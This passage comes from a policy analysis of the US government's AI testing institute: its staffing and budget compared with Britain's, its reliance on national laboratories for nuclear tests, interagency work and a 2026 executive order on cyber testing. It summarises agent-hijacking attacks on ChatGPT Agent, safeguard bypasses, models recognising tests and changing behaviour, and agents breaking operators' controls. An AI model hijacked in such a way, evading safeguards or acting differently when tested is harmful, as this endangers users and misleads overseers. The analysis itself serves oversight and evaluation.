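The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks in the test succeeded against it. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but the staff scored those answers only for compliance and detail and did not check their accuracy.

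### Flaws in American products

The institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 had a more direct effect, because the companies could fix the flaws the testers found. In September, OpenAI said the institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. It let them control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

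Anthropic described similar work with the US and UK institutes in the same month. Their testers had found ways around the safeguards on its models, and Anthropic said it had redesigned some of those safeguards as a result. Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, but OpenAI's account is detailed enough to show what in-house testers can achieve. The testers needed to understand both language models and conventional software security because the attack combined the two.

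### A larger institute in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows what a government can do with more in-house staff. It is part of the British government's science and technology department and, like its American counterpart, dates from November 2023.

Transformer puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times the American one, while the Associated Press story on ABC News puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ because Transformer counts $15 million for the US institute, including half of the $10 million technology loan, and the Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation. The British budgets they imply are closer, at just under $90 million and about $80 million, and rounding or exchange rates could account for the remaining difference.

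IFP makes the gap look much larger by comparing shares of government spending. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its institute if it matched Britain's share. The calculation works only if the US budget is about ten times Britain's. Total federal spending is closer to four times total British government spending, so IFP probably used a narrower measure for Britain.

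The UK institute has more than three times the staff of the US institute and roughly six times the money, so it can spend up to twice as much per employee. Higher salaries probably don't explain most of the difference. The UK institute's job notices have offered technical specialists up to about £145,000, close to the American pay ceiling, through an allowance on top of a normal civil service salary. The rest of the extra money could go to computing, contracts and research grants.

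The UK institute has a large staff but still needs outside help. The taskforce that preceded it began in 2023 with several outside partners, including Trail of Bits, a security company, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that later became METR. The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The UK institute's best-known test of 2026 was of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and that it reached step 22 on average.

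The two institutes used the same network in July to test Kimi K3, an advanced model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them finished in six or seven of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and attackers weren't penalized for setting off alerts, so success on it doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

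The test also shows how a small institute can gain from a larger one. K3 came out on 16 July and the two institutes published their findings on 23 July. They could run only a selection of cyber tests because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, but a week was enough for a useful first comparison.

### Who gets credit in the system cards

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and testing. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by its American counterpart. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British are better at the work.

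The cards suggest that the UK institute had useful access, found real problems and reported them in a form the developers could publish. The lack of American findings is harder to interpret, partly because the developer decides what goes into the card. The US institute may have found nothing new, reported flaws in confidence, tested too late for the card, or looked for something other than weak safeguards.

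The institute's GLM-5.2 report suggests that it was at least testing these companies' models. The report includes scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which would have required the developers' help. But those were tests of ability, and a team can measure how well a model writes exploits without looking for ways around its safeguards. Both companies had publicly credited the institute in 2025, so its absence from the 2026 cards could reflect a real decline in its safeguard testing. A list of the flaws each institute reported, with their severity and how long each took to repair, would be much better evidence, but neither institute has published one.

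### Judging other people's work

The usual argument for in-house experts is that an agency cannot judge outside work it does not understand. Federal procurement rules partly reflect this, since an agency that sponsors a federally funded research center must have enough expertise to evaluate it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Rost (2026) argues more broadly in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes an overseer who can evaluate the system independently. Rost adds that greater transparency may not be enough when models can recognize a test and change their behaviour. The paper is based on one author's ratings of six cases, and Rost presents its patterns as hypotheses.

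The V4 Pro evaluation is a more concrete example. Without technical staff, the government would have had little reason to doubt DeepSeek's claim to be about two months behind. Checking it took people who could run the model properly, notice which benchmarks DeepSeek had left out and choose others. They did not have to invent every test, so their most important contribution was knowing which tests to trust and how to run them. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied one of the private benchmarks on which V4 Pro did poorly, and the institute's main cyber benchmark used challenges from an Arizona State University platform.

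Checking a set of tests takes fewer experts than writing all of them, so the institute doesn't have to outbid industry for a whole research department. This weakens the objection that the government cannot afford technical experts. The institute still has to attract a few people who are as good as the suppliers they check, and the pay gap is widest for senior researchers.

Turnover is a more serious problem for a body of this size. In a team of three, one departure removes a third of the staff and perhaps the only person who understands a particular test. The institute has already lost staff, including two directors who left within months of each other in 2026. Software such as PortBench remains when the people who wrote it leave, but their reasons for designing it as they did may be lost. Some turnover is useful, since people who arrive from industry know how the newest models work. Short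 tours could therefore succeed if the institute also kept a few permanent staff in each team to train newcomers and maintain the tests.

The strongest objection to relying on in-house staff alone is that they cover too few subjects. The published capability tests are mostly about code, mathematics and general science. The biology test in the GLM-5.2 report could show whether the model answered a dangerous question, but not whether the answer would work.

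Later reports can omit even subjects the staff have already covered. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such results. Representative Ro Khanna asked Secretary Lutnick about the omission in a letter (Khanna (2026)), since the AI Action Plan calls for this research. The staff had done this work before, so a lack of skill or tests does not explain the omission.

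The institute's unpublished evaluations may be broader, but its budget still limits what they can cover. The institute needs at least one person in each field who can repeat a supplier's test or explain why it is wrong. It clearly has such people in cyber. It has a small team in chemistry and biology, but it is hard to tell from the team's publications how well it can judge outside work. It has no team for nuclear weapons and would have to rely on the judgement of scientists elsewhere in the government.

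## Using the Department of Energy's national laboratories

Most of the American scientists who design nuclear weapons work at three of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, oversees these three. The department's Office of Science oversees ten others, which mainly do basic research. The institute has to turn to the laboratories for nuclear expertise, but the laboratories have their own missions and funding.

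### Government property, contractors' employees

The federal government owns the laboratories, but at 16 of the 17 a contractor runs the site and employs the scientists. The contractors include universities, companies and nonprofits, according to *National Laboratories* (2013), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office. Federal employees run the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

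A contractor-run laboratory of this kind is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, these centers exist to do research that neither the government nor the private sector could do effectively alone. Each must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it. The laboratories' scientists work for a contractor, so the federal pay scale that restricts the institute's own hiring does not apply to them. But the laboratories' long-term relationship is with the Energy Department, and the institute is an outside customer.

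The laboratories have classified computer systems on which scientists with security clearances can question a model about weapons design. The laboratories' supercomputers simulate nuclear reactions and the effects of weapons, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a short analysis by the think tank CSIS. The same machines could help the institute run large open-weight models, for which it now needs cloud servers.

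The national laboratories also have expertise in chemistry, biology and computer security. GAO's examples of their work for outside customers include a laser system, developed at the Idaho laboratory, that removes traces of chemical weapons from Army equipment. Another example is a study of proteins in lung cancer, for which the Argonne laboratory used its database of protein sequences. Livermore helped build Mjölnir, a platform for testing AI models that energy companies might use. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, users upload a model, attack it and measure how easily an attacker can manipulate it or extract information from it.

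Ten of the laboratories joined the TRAINS taskforce when the institute set it up in November 2024 (Department of Energy, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, 2024). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) sent an applied psychologist and the head of its generative AI work (PNNL, 2024).

### The 2024 memorandum

The Energy and Commerce Departments had agreed on how to work together a few months earlier. The agreement, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*, carries signatures from July and August 2024 and divides the work as follows:

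| Task | Energy Department | Commerce Department, mainly through the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Leads both classified and unclassified tests | Has no assigned role |
| Chemical and biological tests | Carries out classified and unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests |
| Tests of cyber skills, autonomy and loss of control | Has no assigned role | Leads unclassified tests |
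| Access to developers' models | Uses the access Commerce obtains | Negotiates for both departments |
| Supercomputers and secure test systems | Makes its "best effort" to meet requests | Requests access |

Both departments also promised to share their red-teaming methods and results "as appropriate". Commerce would put the Energy Department in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators.

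Under this division of responsibilities, the Energy Department, not the institute, leads even the unclassified tests of AI models for nuclear risks. The AI Action Plan of 2025 later gave the institute the lead in evaluating risks from all these weapons, but the weapons scientists stayed at the Energy Department's laboratories. In practice, the institute can request a nuclear-risk test and get access to the model, but it needs the Energy Department to carry out the test.

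Each department pays its own costs and manages its own staff, and the memorandum provides for no payments between them. All of the work depends on whether money and people are available. Laboratory staff take part "at the direction of DOE or NNSA", so if the institute wanted a particular Livermore scientist for a month, it would need both her agreement and that of the laboratory's federal sponsor.

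The memorandum does not specify who owns the results or who may publish them. It covers the marking of sensitive information but leaves the details on companies' proprietary information to later agreements between the two departments' coordinators and lawyers. If the institute wanted to publish a warning about a model and the Energy Department objected, the memorandum would provide no way to settle the dispute.

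The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and either department can withdraw with 30 days' notice. If neither does, it will expire around August 2029.

### From a request to the start of work

If the Energy Department regards a test as part of its own mission, it can fund the work from its own budget. The institute gets help at little cost, but the department decides how much work to do and when. If the institute pays, the work becomes a "strategic partnership project", the department's term for laboratory work that its own budget does not directly fund. The department's order *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (5 August 2026) sets the rules for doing such work for other federal agencies.

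Suppose a developer offers the institute an unreleased model, and the institute wants to pay weapons scientists to find out whether the model gives useful help with a nuclear device. The request goes through four steps:

1. The institute and the laboratory agree on the work and its estimated cost.
2. The institute confirms in writing that the purchase complies with federal competition rules and the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency buy services from another. It also states that, to the best of its knowledge, the laboratory will not compete directly with private companies.
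3. A federal contracting officer certifies that the project fits the missions of the department and the laboratory, does not harm their existing programs, does not compete directly with companies and does not create a future burden for the department.
4. The institute commits its money, and the contracting officer adds the work and the money to the laboratory's contract.

The laboratory cannot start until all four steps are complete. NLR, the energy laboratory in Colorado formerly called NREL, expects to complete its technology partnership agreements within 45 business days and then takes 5–15 business days to process the partner's payment, for a total of 10 to 12 weeks. NLR's timetable covers commercial partnerships too, so it is only a rough guide to how long a federal agency would wait. But under the executive order of June 2026, developers give the government at most 30 days with a model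 before they release it to other partners. If the institute began the paperwork when the model arrived, the laboratory probably could not start testing in time.

The order offers two ways to save time. An umbrella agreement sets the general terms once for all of an agency's projects. Under a "master scope of work", a federal officer certifies a whole category of work in advance, and the laboratory then decides whether each new project belongs to it. But for classified work, the laboratory can use a master scope only with specific approval from a federal security official, which the institute would have to obtain before it knew which model it wanted to test.

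The institute also has to pay the full cost of the laboratories' work. NNSA's *Strategic Partnership Projects (SPP)* describes work for other agencies as "100% reimbursable". The cost includes overhead, part of which can fund research that the laboratory chooses for itself. The Office of Science's laboratories have added a 1% federal charge since October 2025, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science*. Assuming a laboratory scientist costs $500,000 a year with overhead, five scientists working for three months would cost $625,000. That is about 6% of the institute's annual appropriation, spent on one subject and perhaps one model.

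A laboratory's customers may find it hard to check their bills. GAO found in 2013 that 12 of the 17 laboratories had few or no written procedures for budgeting outside projects and charging costs to them. Some customers paid too much and others too little. At Lawrence Berkeley, customers did not cover an estimated $400,000 in administrative costs. The department may have fixed these problems since, but GAO reported in 2025 that contractors at NNSA's eight laboratories and production plants still tracked costs in different ways. The institute would therefore struggle to compare prices at, say, Los Alamos and Livermore.

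Even when the institute pays the full cost of a project, the work must not disrupt the Department of Energy's own programs. If the weapons program needs the same physicist, the institute has to wait. The Department of Homeland Security is in a better position, because a 2002 law lets the laboratories treat its work as equal to their own.

The Office of Science also worries that too many small outside projects could distract a laboratory, and that the sudden end of a large one could force layoffs. It therefore pays particular attention when outside work approaches 20% of a laboratory's budget. The institute's projects would be too small to matter for that threshold, but its uncertain funding could make a laboratory reluctant to hire staff for them.

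The rule against competing with companies affects some tests more than others. Companies sell red-teaming of AI models, so a laboratory that offered the institute ordinary cyber tests might be competing with them. A classified nuclear test is much less likely to raise this problem, since few companies could offer one.

The department's order does not cover staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so the institute could borrow one expert for a year without going through the four steps. The loan would not give the institute access to the laboratory's classified computers or to the colleagues the expert would normally consult.

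### Why nuclear tests need cleared scientists

A nuclear evaluation has the same stages as any other, but secrecy complicates each one. The threat model depends on knowing which steps in building a weapon are hardest, and a question about one of those steps can reveal that it is hard. The answer key contains secret information. Even a grade can be sensitive, because telling a developer that its model answered correctly would confirm what had been only a guess.

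The model's answers may also need protection, because a model trained only on public documents could combine information from them into something a government expert would recognize as classified. The testers therefore need to run the model and store the transcripts somewhere secure, and the developer's ordinary servers may not be suitable.

For these reasons, only people with a clearance and a need to know the information can write the questions and grade the answers. They also have to understand the physics and engineering. The institute could get clearances for its software engineers, but they still could not judge whether a proposed design would work.

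Some nuclear questions, such as textbook problems about reactors, are harmless enough for anyone to use. They test whether a model knows the general science, and the institute could write and grade them with a little help. But thousands of students can solve such problems and still could not build a weapon, so a good score would be weak evidence that the model could help someone past the hardest steps of building one.

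### NNSA's work with Anthropic

NNSA began assessing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in April 2024, according to Anthropic. This was four months before the memorandum was complete. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic did not sign its testing agreement with the institute until that August. NNSA therefore did not need the institute to get it access to the models. In October 2024, a presidential memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings.

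Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) red-teamed Anthropic's models in a secure environment for a year. They then listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was written at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. This solved part of the secrecy problem, because the company could use NNSA's judgement without learning the secrets behind it.

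Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones. To protect its users' privacy, the company tested the classifier on prompts it had invented. It sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the process. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

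The classifier, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also show roughly what the test contained. All the errors were concerning prompts that the classifier missed, so if *h* is the proportion of concerning prompts,

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, and *h* ≈ 0.73.

In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign. Flagging none of the benign prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that flags almost 4% of benign prompts would get the same result on a set of 80 about one time in twenty.

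Small error rates matter because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose users have 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are concerning. A classifier that catches 94.8% of the concerning ones and flags 1% of the rest would produce about 95 correct flags and 999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

Anthropic found false positives when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations about the news. When the company's system then summarized several flagged conversations together, it identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The company offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

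This result was useful, and neither side could easily have produced it alone, because NNSA knew what to look for and Anthropic had the engineers and the user traffic. But a classifier that recognizes a dangerous subject does not measure how much help the model could give. Anthropic's account contains no results from the year of red-teaming, so the public cannot tell how much Claude knew about building a weapon.

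### What the institute can check

Under the memorandum, the Energy Department can brief cleared Commerce staff on the "outcomes and conclusions" of classified tests if they need to know them. Such a briefing does not give staff access to the questions, answers and transcripts, so an institute employee might learn that a laboratory considers a model low-risk without being able to see why.

She could still check much of how the laboratory ran the test, such as whether the testers had the right version of the model, switched off its safeguards and gave it suitable tools and enough attempts. Setting up a test properly takes experience with language models more than knowledge of weapons, so the weapons scientists may well need the institute's help.

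The institute could also ask a second laboratory to grade the same answers without seeing the first laboratory's grades. It could then compare the two sets of grades without reading the answers itself. Suppose each laboratory judges 80 of 100 answers useless to a weapon builder and 20 useful, and they agree on 90. By chance they would agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Agreement on 90 is good evidence that the graders apply similar standards, although two laboratories with the same training and assumptions could make the same mistake.

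The institute cannot judge whether the answers are right or whether the questions cover the steps that matter most. It also cannot tell from a briefing whether "low risk" means that the model can provide no useful information or only information that a trained physicist already has. To judge these points, the institute would need at least one nuclear scientist on its own staff with a security clearance and permission to see the full record.

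The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, according to ExecutiveGov. They make it easier to bring a model to the laboratories' scientists, but they do not entitle the institute's own staff to see the classified answers.

### Money, orders and commercial partners

The laboratories have little financial reason to please the institute. In fiscal 2024 the Office of Science's laboratories received about $1.26 billion for strategic partnership projects, and the institute's entire $10 million appropriation would be less than 1% of that. A laboratory could report an unwelcome result without fearing for its budget. For the same reason, the institute has little leverage if the work is late or poor.

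The Energy Department has much more influence. It supplies most of the laboratories' money, directs their part in the joint work and applies its own classification rules to the results. Classification protects real secrets, but it could also keep an embarrassing result from the public, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing. Using a laboratory could therefore protect a test from pressure within the Commerce Department but leave it open to pressure from the energy secretary, another member of the president's cabinet.

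The department also partners with the companies whose models its scientists test. Its largest AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The program aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by linking AI systems with the laboratories' computers, data and experiments, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. ExecutiveGov's *INL, NVIDIA Partner to Advance AI-Driven Nuclear Deployment* reports that in December 2025 the department signed Genesis agreements with 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chip company Nvidia.

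Among the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS. CSIS also reports that Congress provided $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to work with industry on new AI models. In July 2026, Los Alamos and Sandia took the lead on 13 Genesis Mission projects, on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). NNSA has used AI to help develop a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide (NNSA, 2026).

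These partnerships could bias the tests even if nobody asks a scientist to change a grade. Department officials who need a company's help to meet a Genesis target have a reason to avoid a public dispute with it. A laboratory that already uses a company's model would have to justify relying on it if the laboratory's own testers found it dangerous. The companies also have an interest in good relations. Axios noted in 2024 that AI developers were racing for government contracts, and a favourable word from NNSA would help them win them.

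The Anthropic classifier shows a milder version of the problem. NNSA supplied the list of warning signs and then confirmed that the classifier sorted the test prompts correctly. If its staff had left an important sign off the list, they would probably have missed it again when they checked the results. The usual remedy is a reviewer who did not help design the safeguard. The institute could have filled that role if it had employed someone with the necessary knowledge.

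The laboratories could also be biased toward overstating risk. Weapons scientists spend their careers on catastrophic risks, and evidence of a new one could bring their laboratory money and influence. They may be more likely than a developer to treat a partly correct answer as dangerous. The public record contains no clear example of bias in either direction, but this is weak evidence because most of the results are secret.

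The argument for close ties between the laboratories and AI developers is that the laboratories could do little testing otherwise, because their scientists see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Once a company has installed a model on a laboratory's computers, staff can ask it sensitive questions without sending them to the company's servers. They also learn from daily use what the model does well and how to get the best results from it, so they are less likely to underestimate it in a test. After a year of cooperation, Anthropic changed its product, which a critical report from an agency without such ties might not have achieved.

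CSIS supports closer cooperation but warns that each new partner and cloud connection gives foreign spies another way in, and that an attack on a company's model at a weapons laboratory could look like an attack on the nuclear program. Tighter security would reduce that danger but could make it slower to bring in a new model for testing.

The institute cannot stand apart from the Energy Department's partnerships, because its own parent agency joined the Genesis Mission on 4 August 2026, with two projects on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST (2026)). A laboratory's commercial ties matter less when someone outside the partnership can repeat its test. For an unclassified cyber test, the institute's staff can run the same tasks and compare the scores, so the ties need not be a serious obstacle. They are harder to discount for a nuclear test, which only other laboratories under the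 same department can repeat.

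## Working with other federal agencies

The institute depends on the Energy Department for expertise on nuclear weapons, but it can turn to several agencies for other subjects. These agencies collect intelligence, defend networks or fund medical research, and they are most likely to help with a test that also serves that work.

### What each agency knows

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its analysts see how foreign governments' hackers work, so they can tell the institute's cyber team whether a model offers a skill that real attackers lack. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd (2026) called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and asked that the institute keep working with the agency.

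The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. If the institute built a copy of a hospital's network for a test, a CISA specialist could say whether real hospital networks have the same weaknesses.

The Defense Department can judge whether a model would help an enemy with conventional military tasks, a subject for which the institute has no team. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out biomedical research, know which laboratory steps usually fail, so they could check whether a model's biology answers would work. The institute's staff did not do this in their published test of GLM-5.2. But the NIH focuses mainly on medicine, and the institute would need other experts to judge whether someone could turn a dangerous microbe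 into a weapon.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The institute brought these agencies together in the TRAINS taskforce on 20 November 2024, two weeks after the presidential election. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that the institute's future was in doubt because Donald Trump planned to repeal the executive order behind it. The taskforce survived the change of administration.

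The taskforce's founding members were the NIH and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The Defense Department's members included the NSA and the office that leads the department's work on AI, and CISA took part for Homeland Security. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's announcement, but the update does not list the new agencies. The members agreed to lend experts, equipment and other resources, and to work together on developing new tests, assessing risks and red-teaming.

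As chair, the institute supplies access to the models. Its agreements with developers allow specialists from across the government to join its tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An NIH biologist can test an unreleased model without her agency negotiating with the developer, and the institute doesn't have to hire its own biologist. But the announcement gives the chair no power to order another agency to take part or meet a deadline. If a foreign attack keeps the NSA's specialists busy, the institute has to wait or test without them.

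No results from the taskforce's tests are public. NIST does not say how many of the institute's more than 40 evaluations involved other agencies. The taskforce's membership has grown, which suggests that agencies find it useful, perhaps partly because it gives them an early look at new models. But the growth does not show how much testing they do, and ten agencies that each sent one person to an occasional meeting would add little capacity.

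The best public evidence of joint work is the guidance on AI incidents that the institute wrote with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance contains ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break their operators' rules or controls during training or testing. Developers should, for example, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work. The institute contributed its experience of running secure tests, and members of its consortium commented on the text. The agencies published the guidance even though the institute had stopped publishing its evaluations, so working with the NSA does not in itself rule out a public result.

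### Helping the General Services Administration

Expertise also flows out of the institute. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. GSA runs USAi, a platform on which federal agencies can try out and compare AI tools. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, lists what the institute agreed to help with:

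- ways to measure how well AI systems perform in an agency's own work, including their security and reliability;
- methods for studying how employees use the platform;
- guidelines for testing a tool before an agency adopts it, and software for measuring its performance afterwards;
- other resources to help agencies buy and use AI.

This work could give the institute evidence of how AI performs in ordinary jobs, which laboratory-style tests don't provide. It could also give developers a stronger reason to fix faults, since a poor result might lose them government sales. But GSA set up USAi to help agencies adopt AI, so it has an interest in tests that are quick and not too hard to pass.

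This work could take considerable staff time. If the GSA work occupied one person full time, and each of ten taskforce members needed two hours of staff time a week, the total would equal one and a half full-time staff, or about 8% of the roughly 18 people who evaluate models on a $10 million budget. If the person working for GSA came from Applied Systems, the team that studies AI in real use, that team would lose a third of its staff.

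Some of the institute's work for other agencies also helps its own testing. For example, a method for checking whether an AI agent completed a task correctly may be useful both in a government office and in a cyber evaluation. Advice on buying software is less useful for testing whether a model can help someone make a poison. The institute has so few staff that it has to turn down some requests from other agencies, but as a small unit inside the Commerce Department, it may find it hard to refuse a White House priority.

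### The executive order of June 2026

Until June 2026 the institute was the government's main tester of unreleased models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave much of the responsibility for cyber testing to other agencies. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the main duties as follows:

| Agency | Duty | Deadline in 2026 |
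|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | 2 July |
| CISA | Speed up the defence of civilian federal networks, and help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cyber tools, including advanced models | 2 July |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and a voluntary framework for early access | 1 August |
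| NSA director | Make the determination on "covered frontier models" | None |
| Commerce, through NIST | Give advice on the classified process and the framework | 1 August |

A "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber abilities reach a classified threshold. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, offer early access to it. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, to use the model before its general release.

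The NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. Commerce is not on that list. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order's wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both, and objects that the NSA would set the standard and then judge models against it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes.

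The order does not mention the institute or cancel its agreements with developers. The order's testing provisions cover only cyber abilities, so chemistry, biology, the hijacking of agents and comparisons with foreign models remain the institute's work. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that some administration officials thought the order had given a new group the work the institute was already doing. The Journal's sources said the institute was still testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the institute "plays a role" in the new framework but did not say what role.

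### How far the new arrangement has come

The administration says it finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then reviewed the finished version with a larger group of companies on 4 August. The White House announced no agreements after that meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

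The administration did not publish the framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of its contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework applies only to closed models, whose trained parameters the developer keeps private, and it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" abilities or a national-security risk. During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log all access. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

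Because these rules exclude open models, the institute still has to assess systems such as GLM-5.2 without help from the framework. The limits on access may also shut out institute staff who lack a security clearance, even if they know more about testing language models than the officials who have access.

Other parts of the order are progressing at different rates. The White House has launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, which The Next Web describes as the companion to the model framework. Its purpose is similar to that of the Treasury's clearinghouse. The order also expands the US Tech Force's recruitment of cyber specialists, but the program had hired only ten employees of any kind when Trump signed the order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The agencies with new duties may therefore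 be short of the same kinds of experts as the institute.

Neither the threshold nor the benchmark is public, and the order does not require the NSA to announce its decisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has designated any models, or how many.

The government was already reviewing models before the framework was ready. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the earlier export controls may make developers hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

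### Added capacity or lost decisions

The order adds the most expertise in cyber testing, where the institute is already strong. The new process does not cover nuclear weapons, biology or chemistry, where the institute most needs help. The NSA can still improve cyber tests with intelligence about real attackers, but it could have done so through TRAINS without taking over the decision.

The institute keeps more independence under TRAINS than under the order. When an NSA specialist joins one of its tests through TRAINS, the institute still arranges the access and can decide what to conclude. Under the order, the institute's parent agency gives advice and the NSA director makes the determination.

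The new decision-makers also want to use the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A model that finds unknown software flaws could help the NSA spy on foreign networks, and CISA has orders to help hospitals and banks get such models for defence. This could bias the agencies' decisions. An agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low so that more models qualify, and once it relies on a model, it has a reason to play down the risks of its release.

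OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws the institute found in ChatGPT Agent, but if testers found a way to hijack another AI agent used around the world, the NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret for a while and use it against foreign targets. The Treasury's clearinghouse should create some pressure to fix such flaws, but the order does not specify what happens when the agencies disagree. The institute's mission includes promoting American technology, so it has interests of its own, but it does not need the flaws for operations.

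Some of the secrecy makes sense, because test questions have to stay private and foreign governments might learn from a published threshold which abilities the NSA fears most. But a tester can keep the tasks private and still publish scores, as the institute did with PortBench. The framework is not classified under the order, so the White House could release the rules and still protect the benchmark.

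Security agencies may also pay less attention to other kinds of harm. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. None of the taskforce's founding members has protecting against these risks as its main job. The institute's work on AI in everyday use is more closely related to them, but it is also the most likely to lose staff when a security agency asks for help.

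The institute's cyber team could provide some of the outside check that the Federation of American Scientists finds missing, because it has its own tests and can get models from several of the same developers. If it ranked two models in a different order from the NSA, at least one agency would have reason to recheck its tasks or set-up. The team would need the NSA's results to make that comparison. The order provides for sharing them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require the NSA to give them to the institute.

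## Paying or partnering with outside evaluators

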